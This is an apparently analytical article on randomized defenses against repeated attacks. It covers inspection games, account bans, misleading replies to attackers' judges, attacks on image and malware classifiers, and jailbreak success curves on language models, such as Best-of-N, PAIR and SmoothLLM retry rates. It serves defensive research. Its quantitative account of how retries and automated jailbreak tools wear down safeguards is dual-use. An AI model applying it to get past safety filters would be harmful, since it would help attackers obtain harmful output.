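If the checker runs on one request in ten, an attack that always beats the cheap defense has a 90 percent chance of eventually succeeding. The chance is 82 percent for an attack that beats the defense half the time, and 8.3 percent for one that beats it once in a hundred attempts. That last attack needs about a hundred attempts, and at least one of them will almost certainly go to the checker.

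If the checker blocked the answer but left the account open, the same attacker would need 111 attempts on average, compared with 100 without the checker. With the ban, the chance of stopping the attack is 92 percent, and the checker uses a tenth of the computation needed to examine every attempt. If the checker recognizes only half of the attempts it examines, q effectively falls to 0.05, and the attacker's chance of success rises to 16 percent.

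Game theorists call this an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who has an incentive to break a rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the subject to work by Dresher and Kuhn on verifying arms-reduction treaties. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector who has m inspections to spread over n periods. The game ends if an inspection coincides with a violation, and the inspector never learns about violations in periods without an inspection. The violator may want one success or several, each with its own reward, and can see when past inspections took place.

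von Stengel's main result is that the best chance of inspecting in any period depends on the periods and inspections left and on the penalty for getting caught. It doesn't depend on how many violations the other side plans or what they are worth. This is convenient for a developer, who usually doesn't know what an attacker is after.

Suppose there are ten periods and two inspections, and a caught violator loses only the reward for that violation. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 0.2, and a violator who wants one success gets it with probability 0.8. A violator who wants as many successes as possible gets 2.67 on average, compared with eight if the inspections were predictable. If getting caught also brings a penalty equal to the reward, the violator's expected payoff from a single violation falls from 0.8 to 0.64 times the reward.

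Once the inspections run out, the violator can break the rules without risk of inspection. A developer who runs a fixed number of checks per day has the same problem if attackers can tell when the checks have run out. Checking each request independently with the same probability avoids this, though the number of checks then varies from day to day.

von Stengel also considers an inspector who can announce a random schedule and be trusted to keep to it. If getting caught is worse for the violator than obeying the rule, the violator obeys as long as any inspections remain. In the game without an announcement, the violator breaks the rule some of the time. The inspector uses the same random schedule in both cases and gains simply from committing to it.

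A jailbreaker who gets caught may lose no more than the price of the account. If the developer checks each request with probability q, an attempt that always beats the cheap defense gains v with probability 1 − q and loses a with probability q, so the checks deter the attacker only if q is greater than v/(v + a). When an account costs 100, checking one request in five deters an attacker who would gain less than 25. Deterring one who would gain 900 requires checking more than nine requests in ten, so the developer might as well check them all.

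### Bans on harmless users

The analysis so far assumes that bans have no downside for the developer. In practice, b has to be low because filters also refuse harmless requests, and a ban harms a customer far more than a refusal does.

Suppose a service wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless requests, and each refusal has a one in ten chance of closing the account. A harmless user who sends 100 requests has a 9.5 percent chance of losing the account. With a million such users and 100 jailbreakers, the service would ban about 95,000 harmless people. A low error rate per request doesn't help much when people send many requests. Chen and colleagues set their detector to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary images and acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. If flags were independent, a user who sent 1,000 images would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one flag.

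A developer can instead ban a user only after several refusals. Banning on the third refusal is the same as an attempt limit of K = 3, so the attacker's chance of success is 0.587 against the mixture and 0.875 against a single defense. Banning after each refusal with probability 1/3 allows the same number of failures on average but lowers these chances to 0.507 and 0.75, because, by Jensen's inequality again, an early ban hurts the attacker more than a late one helps. But a harmless user who is wrongly refused once has a one-in-three chance of being banned under the random rule and no chance under the fixed rule. Randomness here hurts harmless users more than attackers, so most developers would probably prefer the fixed rule.

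If the service never resets its count of refusals, it will gradually ban more harmless users, since about 8 percent of the harmless users above would reach three refusals within 100 requests. If it counts refusals only within each block of ten requests, the number banned falls to about 1,100 in a million. An attacker who knows the rule can hide failures among harmless requests, but this takes several extra queries for each attempt.

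Some users are wrongly refused more often than others, which these figures also ignore. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a security researcher who asks about malware might be wrongly refused ten times as often. At a 10 percent refusal rate, the three-in-ten rule would close such a user's account within 100 requests more than half the time.

Bans also take away the benefit that honest users of a mixture got from free retries. When refusals count toward a ban, resending a refused request is risky, so cautious users will stop doing it, while determined attackers with spare accounts will continue.

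A ban can reveal to the attacker that something in the last few queries set off the detector. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying the ban, either by a random number of queries or until the account reaches one of a few preset totals. The attacker then learns less from each lost account but gets some extra queries before losing it.

### Many attackers who learn

A ban stops one account, but a popular service has many attackers. If a single success is enough to cause the harm, for instance because the instructions then spread, ten attackers with one attempt each are as dangerous as one attacker with ten free attempts. Against the mixture, at least one of the ten succeeds with probability 0.947.

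Lohn models this for cyberattacks by adding detection to the attacker who learns to pass n defenses one at a time, with n(1 − p)/p failures on average. Each failure exposes the attacker to detection with probability d. When the defender detects an attacker, all defenses return to full strength, and attackers don't share what they learn. Lohn takes the chance that one attacker finishes undetected to be

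(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

With 15 defenses, p and d both at 5 percent, and 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is below 5 percent. Doubling the number of defenses would reduce it to about one in 50 million. Lohn concludes that modest improvements in the number of defenses, p, or d can offset enormous growth in the number of attackers.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some need far fewer, and they are the ones who escape detection. The ban formula accounts for this variation. An attacker beats one defense before detection with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05), or 0.513, and all 15 with probability 0.513^15, or about 1 in 22,000, which is a hundred times Lohn's figure. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 99 percent.

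Lohn's conclusion about scaling still holds after the correction. With 22 defenses instead of 15, the chance of a breach falls below 5 percent again, and each further defense offsets roughly a doubling of the number of attackers. The conclusion applies less well to jailbreaks, because jailbreakers share methods and banning one of them doesn't fix the model's vulnerability. It also holds only for stacks, not for mixtures.

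### Replies that mislead the attacker

All these calculations assume that attackers know when they have succeeded. Automated attackers often use their own judge program to check replies, and the chance that it makes at least one mistake grows with each retry. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that a judge that wrongly reports success on 1 percent of failures would report at least one success in 50 failed attempts about 39.5 percent of the time.

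Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, propose causing such mistakes on purpose. They work for Keysight, a security vendor, so they have some interest in the result. When their defense detects a jailbreak, it returns a cooperative-sounding reply with no usable content instead of refusing, then asks a question to keep the conversation going. The attacker's judge may score this reply as a success, and the attacker must check by hand to find out whether it is one.

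Let β be the share of harmful answers the defense misses, γ the chance that the judge accepts a misleading reply, and δ the chance that it overlooks a real success. If the attacker can check only V apparent successes, then however many attempts the attacker makes, the chance of finding a real one is at most

1 − (1 + β(1 − δ) / (γ(1 − β)))^(−V)

This is another form of the retry formula, in which the attacker has V attempts and each succeeds with the probability that an apparent success is real. With ordinary refusals, γ is zero, every apparent success is real in the paper's worst case, and enough attempts always work.

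If V = 1 and the judge never overlooks a real success, the bound is β/(β + (1 − β)γ), which is the ban formula with γ in place of b. A misleading reply that uses up the attacker's only check ends the search as a ban would, but the attacker can't get around it with a new account. In the running example, replies that fool the judge half the time would limit the attacker's success probability to 0.406 against the mixture and 0.667 against a single defense.

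The bound applies only when checking a result is slow or expensive. Someone who wants working code can test it by running it, and Soosahabi and Namsani say their model excludes attacks with such cheap, direct verification. They also assume that the judge's errors are independent of the defense's, given the answer's content. Their bound covers one round of the search, so it does not cover all 50 checks made by an attacker who checks five results in each of ten rounds.

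They tested the idea with three programs that automatically write and refine jailbreaks, each on 50 harmful goals. The targets were Vicuna-13B and a model altered to remove its refusals, both protected by the classifier Llama Guard 3. They verified the results with two other models and settled disagreements by hand.

| Attack program | Verified successes with refusals (Vicuna, altered model) | Verified successes with misleading replies (Vicuna, altered model) |
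|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 10, 10 | 0, 1 |
| PAIR | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 3, 8 | 0, 0 |

Most of the GPTFuzz and PAIR runs stopped early because the judge accepted a misleading reply. An attacker who expects misleading replies can do better. When Soosahabi and Namsani warned PAIR's judge about them and required each apparent success to work in two of three repeats, PAIR succeeded on 2 goals, compared with 5 when the defense simply refused. With 50 goals, that difference could easily be due to chance.

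They also estimated what attackers would gain from combining six judges. The strictest combination accepted 8 percent of misleading replies and overlooked 18 percent of real successes, while the loosest accepted 71 percent and overlooked 3 percent. If the defense misses 5 percent of harmful answers, switching from the loosest combination to the strictest raises the bound on the attacker's chance of success from 0.067 to 0.35 with one check, and from 0.29 to 0.88 with five. The defense therefore barely limits a patient attacker with good judges, and protection depends mostly on how many results the attacker can check.

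Soosahabi and Namsani didn't study the effect on harmless users, and they acknowledge that a clear refusal may sometimes be necessary. If the filter wrongly flagged a request, the user would get a fluent but useless answer, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. They might mistake it for a real answer and not think to rephrase the question.

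## Experiments on image and malware classifiers

The calculations so far take the attacker's chance of success as given, but in practice testers have to measure it, which is easier for image and malware classifiers than for language models. Each image or program has a known correct label, testers can limit how much the attacker may change it, and anyone who holds the classifier can calculate which changes harm it most. The older tests of randomized defenses on these classifiers are therefore better controlled than any tests on jailbreaks. They also show that a mixture can easily seem more robust than it is if testers use a weak attack.

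### A mixture of two image classifiers

Pinot and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. Their mixture sent each image to a main neural network with probability 0.8 and to a companion network with probability 0.2. They trained the main network adversarially, which means altering the training images to fool the network and teaching it to label them correctly anyway. They then altered images to fool the main network and trained the companion on those images in the ordinary way.

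The attacker knew both networks and the odds, and could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. The attack made 100 small changes to each image, each time adjusting every pixel in the direction calculated to increase the classifier's error. Because the defense was random, the attack used the average error of the two networks, weighted by the odds. The mixture labeled 55 percent of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 42 percent for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the figures were 40 and 26 percent. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the mixture labeled 80 percent correctly, compared with 83 percent for the single network.

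Some arithmetic casts doubt on the 55 percent. Suppose the attacker ignores the companion and attacks only the main network. If the main network is as strong as the single network in the comparison, it gets 42 percent right. The companion gets at most 100 percent right, so the mixture's accuracy is at most

0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.536

An attack that accounts for both networks should leave the mixture no more accurate than that. This attack left it more accurate, so it probably missed alterations that a cruder attack would have found.

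### Why the attack missed

Dbouk and Shanbhag explained the problem in their 2022 paper with a drawing of two classifiers that have straight boundaries and are each used half the time. We can add numbers by treating an image as a point on a flat surface and letting the attacker move it by a distance of up to 1. The boundary of classifier f₁ is 0.8 to the right of the point, and the boundary of f₂ is 0.8 above it. Moving the point 0.9 to the right fools f₁, and moving it 0.9 upward fools f₂, so either move beats the mixture half the time.

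The attack in Pinot and colleagues' test moves the image in the direction that increases the two classifiers' average error fastest, which is the diagonal. A diagonal move of length 1 takes the image only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 up, so it crosses neither boundary. The tester concludes that the mixture is 100 percent accurate on this image, but its accuracy under attack is 50 percent.

For classifiers with straight boundaries, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that each step of the averaged attack is a step against an in-between classifier that may not be in the mixture. If the steps against the two classifiers point in opposite directions, they can also cancel out, and the attack stops moving. Adding starting points didn't fix this. With ten random starts, the attack left one mixture at 63.0 percent accuracy, compared with 61.1 percent from a single ordinary start. The extra starts found alterations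 with a higher average error, but those were not the ones that fooled the networks most often.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, beginning with the one the defender uses most. For each, it finds the smallest change to the image that crosses that classifier's boundary, combines it with the changes so far, and keeps the result unless it makes the mixture more accurate. If the boundaries are straight and every classifier labels the original image correctly, ARC always finds a successful alteration when one exists, though not necessarily the best one.

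The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each of five network designs labeled correctly when attacks could change each color value by at most 8 steps.

| Network design | Single adversarially trained network | Mixture, averaged attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
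| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

The main results cover 16 combinations of network design, image set and type of limit. In all 16, the mixture did better than the single network against the averaged attack and worse against ARC.

The mixtures used the main network about 90 percent of the time. For ResNet-20, 90 percent of 45.7 is 41.1, close to the 40.7 that ARC left, so the companion contributed almost nothing. It had been trained against attacks on the main network but not against attacks on itself, and ARC could evidently fool both networks with the same alteration. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the odds of using each network, the mixture did best when it always used the main one.

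A year later they proved that mixing helps only if R is larger than the difference between the two risks. An attacker could fool the main ResNet-20 on about 54 percent of images and the companion on nearly all of them. Mixing would therefore have helped only if, on more than 46 percent of all images, the attacker could fool each network but not both with the same alteration. That is about five-sixths of the images on which the main network was vulnerable.

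They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network labeled about 87 percent of images correctly when the attack was built for one of the other two, and almost none when it was built for that network. An attack on just one of them would leave an even mixture with about 58 percent accuracy (two-thirds of 87). The averaged attack left 43.4 percent, and ARC left only 14.9 percent. An attack built for all three usually fooled more than one, so how well attacks on one network carry over to the others is a poor guide to the value of randomizing.

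### Resubmitting the same image

An attacker who can retry may not need a clever attack. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* tested this on randomized smoothing, which resembles SmoothLLM but adds noise to copies of an image instead of scrambling copies of a prompt.

In the experiment, the classifier labeled 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. The copies were shuffled into groups, and a vote within each group produced one label. The share of groups with the wrong label gave the chance that a single submission of the image is misclassified. An attacker who only resubmitted the same image brought the random version's accuracy below that of a version with fixed noise at every group size, including the 100 copies used in the original defense.

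A vote of 100 copies still leaves enough randomness to exploit on images where the vote is close. If an image has two plausible labels and each noisy copy gets the correct one 52 percent of the time, the majority of 100 copies is correct in about 62 percent of submissions, and the chance of getting ten submissions in a row right is under 1 percent. If each copy is right 60 percent of the time, the vote is right about 97 percent of the time, but the chance of getting ten in a row right is still only about 76 percent.

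### When noise misleads the attack

The same paper tests whether randomness helps against an attacker who knows everything about the defense except the noise. The random and frozen versions of smoothing were equally robust once the vote used about five copies. The paper also tested a defense that adds noise to an image and then refines it with a second kind of model, and its two versions performed nearly identically.

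The exception was a purification defense, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Its accuracy under attack was 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern, 83 percent with two alternating patterns, and 88 percent with fresh noise every time. Three patterns worked as well as fresh noise. The paper concludes that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning, which is not random, because the defense keeps 76 percent of its robustness with fixed noise. The other quarter or so of the measured robustness depended on randomness.

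That quarter could be real robustness, since an alteration that survives one noise pattern may fail on the next, and perhaps no alteration survives several. But the same gap can appear when a good alteration exists and the attack can't find it. The attack calculates each step from the classifier's response under one noise pattern. Under a fixed pattern, each step builds on the last. When the pattern changes between steps, the best direction changes too, so successive steps partly undo each other and the attack may end with an alteration that works under none of the patterns.

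The result with two patterns suggests that the attack was weak. An attacker who prepared an image for one pattern and ignored the other would leave 67 percent accuracy on the first and at most 100 percent on the second. If the defense used each pattern half the time, the average would be at most 83.5 percent. The measured accuracy was 83 percent, so the attack seems to have gained almost nothing from dealing with both patterns, even though there were only two.

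The usual remedy is to average the direction over many noise patterns before each step. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that averaging can fail too, at least when the defense chooses among a few distinct classifiers. Without testing a stronger attack, we can't tell how much of the gap between 67 and 88 percent is due to protection.

### Moving target defenses for malware

A moving target defense changes the model that answers queries, either at random for each query or after some event. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four of these defenses, along with voting defenses and a single adversarially trained network, on two collections of Android programs, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. The classifiers label a program harmless or malicious based on a list of its features, such as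 the permissions it requests.

The attacker in their main query test sees only the verdicts. Starting from a piece of malware, the attacker makes random changes that bring its features closer to those of harmless programs, without altering any feature the malware needs to work, until the program passes as harmless or the attacker reaches the query limit. Averaged over every defense in the test, including those that never change, the attack succeeded on 72 percent of programs for DREBIN, 69 percent for SLEIPNIR and 90.3 percent for AndroZoo.

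Evasion rose with the query limit. Rashid and Such report a strong correlation but plot the curves without listing the values. Against most defenses, an attacker needed fewer than 100 queries on the Android collections and fewer than 150 on the Windows one. An attacker who knew which features were common in harmless programs, and added those first, needed fewer than 80 queries on DREBIN and 44 percent fewer than before on SLEIPNIR. Each query builds on the changes before it, so these queries aren't retries in the sense of the formula 1 − (1 − s)^N, and the curves reflect the attacker's progress as well as luck.

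The averages are weaker evidence about randomizing than they seem, because two of the four moving defenses behaved almost like fixed ones. MTDeep sets the probability of using each model by solving a game, and on this problem the solution was to use one model all the time. DeepMTD replaces its models only when the system is idle, and its answers rarely changed. A third defense, Morphence, replaces its models after 1,000 queries, so an attacker who stays under that limit faces a fixed defense. Rashid and Such worked out the limit by sending the same program thousands of times and watching for the verdict to change.

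StratDef, which draws a model at random for each prediction, is the closest to a mixture with fresh draws. It did well against an attacker who prepared programs in advance by training substitute models on StratDef's predictions and altering malware until it fooled most of the substitutes. On AndroZoo, fewer than 1 percent of these programs got past StratDef. An attacker who could keep querying StratDef was much more successful on the same dataset.

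Rashid and Such also resubmitted each successful program 100 times. After the query attack on DREBIN, programs that had evaded StratDef once evaded it every time, so they must have fooled every model it was actually using. On the other two collections, StratDef's random draw reduced the success rate of these programs to about 54 percent. If they were all equally reliable, the attacker would need just under two submissions on average to get one through again. Programs that had evaded any of the other defenses once evaded it on every attempt.

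One of the voting defenses used the same models as StratDef and called a program malicious if any of them did, which allows an unusually direct comparison between stacking and mixing. On DREBIN, the query attack evaded both defenses about 20 percent of the time, the lowest rate in that test, but the stacked defense raised far more false alarms than StratDef. This is one of the better results for mixing, although the attacker could submit only a limited number of queries and stopped at the first success.

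### Solving for the odds

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, applied the one-shot game to image defenses. They built a table like the one in the running example, with a row for each defense and a column for each attack, and ran every attack against every defense to fill it in. They then used linear programming to find the odds of using each defense that give the highest guaranteed accuracy. The attacker knows all the defenses and submits each image once.

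The experiments used seven defenses on CIFAR-10 and four on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The defenses ranged from random transformations of the image to adversarially trained networks of different designs. The defender could also draw a group of defenses and let them vote, so the result is not always a mixture in the narrow sense of drawing a single defense at random.

The best mixture classified 63 percent of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 percent for the best single defense. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 24.5 and 11 percent. The paper's CIFAR-10 figures for the single defense are inconsistent. One table gives 52 percent, which would reduce the gain from 18 points to 11. When the defender could also reject an image as suspicious if the vote was tied, accuracy under attack rose to 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 57 percent on Tiny ImageNet, but accuracy on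 ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 96 to 83 percent.

An updated version under the same title, by Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025), added a stronger single defense, a network trained partly on images from a diffusion model. This network alone correctly classifies 70 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images. The paper reports gains of 18 points over this network on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain comes from the version that votes and rejects ties, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 7.2 points.

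Without rejection, the benefit was much smaller. Mahmood and colleagues also score each defense by the average of its accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. On Tiny ImageNet, the single network scored 47.25, their best combination without rejection scored 49.3, and their best combination with rejection scored 56.6. The odds of drawing each defense also mattered. On CIFAR-10, combinations that drew defenses with equal odds and let them vote scored at most 77, while the strong single network scored 83.

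The test used 1,000 images per attack, 800 to set the odds and 200 to check them. The odds worked on the new images, but the check used the same attacks that had set them. Each of those attacks targeted only one or two defenses. The argument for combining the defenses was that attacks built for one seldom fooled another, but this was also true of the three networks that ARC defeated.

Mahmood and colleagues then considered a stronger attacker, who picks the best attack for each image separately. With the odds recalculated for this attacker, the version that rejects ties scored 76 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 58 for equal odds. They left out single defenses because developers don't usually design or evaluate them against such an attacker, so the results lack the comparison a developer would most want, between the mixture and its best component used alone. Letting up to eight defenses vote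 improved accuracy over drawing one at a time by only half a point against the weaker attacker, but by 9.9 points against the stronger one.

### From classifiers to language models

Testers of jailbreak defenses can use the same arithmetic that cast doubt on the 55 percent figure above. If an attack succeeds against component A with probability s, and the mixture uses A with probability p, the attack succeeds against the mixture with probability at least ps. In the running example, X alone succeeds against the even mixture with probability at least 0.25. A tester who reports a lower figure has used too weak an attack. The check requires only the test results for each component alone.

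The sizes of the gains and losses don't transfer to jailbreaks. In the image tests, the attacker makes tiny changes to pixels and can calculate the best direction for each. A jailbreaker can rewrite a prompt completely, which leaves more room for a single attack that beats every component. But a jailbreaker who sees only a service's answers can't calculate directions and may never find that attack. These differences have opposite effects, and the classifier experiments can't show which matters more.

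The malware tests resemble jailbreaking more closely than the image tests do. The classifier has two labels, the attacker sees only its verdicts, and the altered program must still work, just as a disguised request must still lead to useful help. But malware either gets past the classifier or doesn't, while a model's answer can be partly useful.

Fixing a classifier's random seed also makes its answers repeatable, which allowed a clean comparison between frozen and fresh noise. A tester who fixes the choice of jailbreak defense still has to account for the language model's own randomness.

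None of these experiments closed an attacker's account after a failure. Rashid and Such recommend combining a moving target defense with a detector that looks for attacks across many queries, because changing models can't by itself reveal that an attack is under way.

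## Experiments on language models

Researchers who test language models usually send each harmful request many times and report ASR@N, the success rate within N attempts. Few of them have tested defenses that choose at random, but the results of these experiments show how fast an attacker's success grows with repeated attempts when some part of the system is random. That growth limits what a randomized defense can achieve.

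### The first curves

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took 159 harmful requests from a public test set and sent each one up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to its text each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6 percent of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged. This rose to 41 percent with 100 altered attempts per request and 78 percent with 10,000. For GPT-4o, the figure with 10,000 attempts was 89 percent.

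They fitted the results with the curve

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b)

where a sets the starting point and b sets how fast success grows. The two Claude figures for many attempts imply a b of about 0.28. The curve through them gives 62 percent at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88 percent at 100,000. Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, such curves predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues concluded that a tester with a small budget can forecast what a richer attacker would achieve, and that the attack might eventually work on any request, though they wanted tests at much larger N to confirm it. The errors had a pattern, however. For the models on which the attack worked best, the forecasts were too low.

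GPT-4o gave harmful help on 56 percent of requests when an attacker sent up to 500 altered versions of each, 22 times the share when the attacker resent each request unaltered. At temperature 0, resending unaltered requests barely raised the share. Even a prompt that had succeeded once worked only about 20 percent of the time when resent, so an attacker needed about five attempts, on average, to repeat the success.

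### Asking again without a disguise

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they first collected each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

| Model | Harmful answer at first | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
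| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so not all of the increase comes from retrying. A program judged every answer. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would flag 63 percent of requests at least once, even for a model that always refused. Its error rate on Olmo-3-7B must have been lower, because it flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for that model. If the errors were spread evenly across requests, the rate there was at most about one in 50,000, but it may have been higher for other models.

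Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer without sampling 10,000 answers per request, which would take a lot of compute. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. A developer could use this method to measure s for a strong component, but it requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

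### Why success grows slowly

The measured share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls much more slowly than (1 − s)^N, the share expected if every request had the same s. The easier requests are broken in the first few attempts, and those that remain are harder on average, so each further attempt breaks a smaller share of them.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method called SABER on this idea. They assume that the values of s across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, this gives

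ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The exponent is α because α controls how many requests have an s close to zero. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with s below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution their share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α).

The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4 from one of the paper's simulations, so s averages 9.1 percent. The last column is for a mixture of two defenses that halves s on every request, the largest reduction possible compared with the better defense alone.

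| Attempts | All requests equal | Requests differ | Requests differ, mixture halves s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 28% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% | 94% |

The mixture's advantage lasts longer here than it would if all requests were equal. At 100 attempts it is still 8 points, compared with about 1 point for equal requests. But it shrinks after that, and by then the attacker has succeeded on most requests.

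SABER forecasts by estimating α from a small test and extending the measured curve. Suppose an attacker breaks 60 percent of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. With ten times as many attempts, the unbroken 40 percent is multiplied by 10^(−0.4), which leaves 16 percent, so the forecast is 84 percent. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline, though the paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the method. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack can be weaker than another on a single attempt but stronger over fifteen, so ranking attacks by single attempts can mislead.

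In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed exponent. In Biroli's model, each request has a barrier E, and an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E) on average. The barriers follow a bell curve across requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted average is 4.40 and the standard deviation is 1.76, so a typical request succeeds in 1.2 percent of attempts. A request two standard deviations easier succeeds in 41 percent, and one two standard deviations harder succeeds in 0.04 percent.

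A bell curve of barriers leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the attacker runs out of unbroken requests sooner. By Biroli's formula, the share of requests still unbroken on this model is about 79 percent after 10 attempts, 37 percent after 100, 7 percent after 1,000 and 0.4 percent after 10,000. A forecast that assumed every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the share by the same factor as the increase from 10 to 100 would give 8 percent after 10,000, which underestimates the attacker's success. An error in that direction would explain why the 2024 forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models.

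Biroli fitted the statistical model to at most 100 altered versions of each request and forecast the results for 10,000. The forecasts held under two automated judges. But most of the tests added random noise to the language model's numerical representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do, and Biroli set the noise so that 1 to 5 percent of attempts succeeded. A smaller test that changed the text itself supported the same structure. The language models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

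The paper also explains a late acceleration that other researchers had reported. Once the attacker has broken all but the hardest request in a test set of 400, the curve follows (1 − s)^N for that request and drops quickly, although the model has not changed.

Both models assume that every request has some chance of succeeding, so both curves approach 100 percent. A fixed filter that always blocks some requests would make the real curve level off below 100 percent. A small test can't show whether a request is always blocked or only rarely succeeds, because 100 failures in a row are compatible with a per-attempt success rate s of up to about 3 percent.

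### Verdicts that change on every attempt

Zhang and colleagues measured randomness in the defense itself, whereas the experiments above measure randomness in the model or in the attacker's prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE did much better than a classifier against single attempts, but its lead had disappeared after 100 attempts, when attacks had succeeded on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. That small difference doesn't show that SAGE was worse, because the count changed from 15 to 8 when they repeated one such measurement.

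To find out where the losses came from, Zhang and colleagues compared four defenses that use a model to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. SAGE has the protected model judge the request and answer it in a single output. LLM Self Defense uses the same model in a separate call, after it has answered. SelfDefend uses a second model that always runs at temperature 0. Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier. They sent one fixed prompt 100 times per request, first with the protected model at temperature 1, then at temperature 0. Each cell gives the number of requests lost, out of 100, in the two conditions.

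| Protected model | No defense | SAGE | LLM Self Defense | SelfDefend | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96, 83 | 59, 16 | 88, 43 | 21, 13 | 9, 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97, 74 | 12, 0 | 58, 31 | 21, 17 | 10, 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98, 86 | 17, 1 | 97, 77 | 20, 16 | 9, 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95, 81 | 25, 14 | not tested | 18, 15 | not tested |

At temperature 0, sending the same prompt a hundred times amounts to little more than one attempt, and SAGE loses almost no requests on Gemma and Qwen, fewer than either defense with a separate judge. At temperature 1, SAGE in effect draws a new verdict on each attempt, and its losses rise as Jensen's inequality predicts.

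Zhang and colleagues discuss a weakness in the comparison. A separate model produces SelfDefend's verdict, so the protected model's temperature can't change it, and part of the result is therefore true by construction. They answer that the design didn't fix the size of the effect. Removing sampling cut the losses by a larger share with SAGE than with no defense, and the extra reduction was 1.9 to 6.8 times the undefended model's own reduction. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend could still be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −7 to +60 points.

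LLM Self Defense also uses the protected model as its judge, but sampling affected it less than it affected SAGE. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute SAGE's greater sensitivity more to putting the verdict and answer in one piece of text than to the choice of judge. The evidence for this explanation is weak because it covers only three models, and the two defenses also differ in their instructions and in the text they check.

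Another drawback of taking verdicts from the protected model is that their quality varies from model to model. SAGE's instructions led Qwen and Gemma to refuse in 97 percent of attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B treated the safety assessment as one more task and refused in only 33 percent. SelfDefend's separate judge blocked about 82 percent whichever model it protected. A developer who includes a defense like SAGE in a mixture would have to remeasure its strength after every change of model.

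### Randomness combined with a vote

SmoothLLM, from 2023, takes a vote over several randomly scrambled copies of the prompt, but it scrambles new copies for every request. A jailbreak that beats a vote of eleven copies in about 8 percent of attempts would therefore have about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

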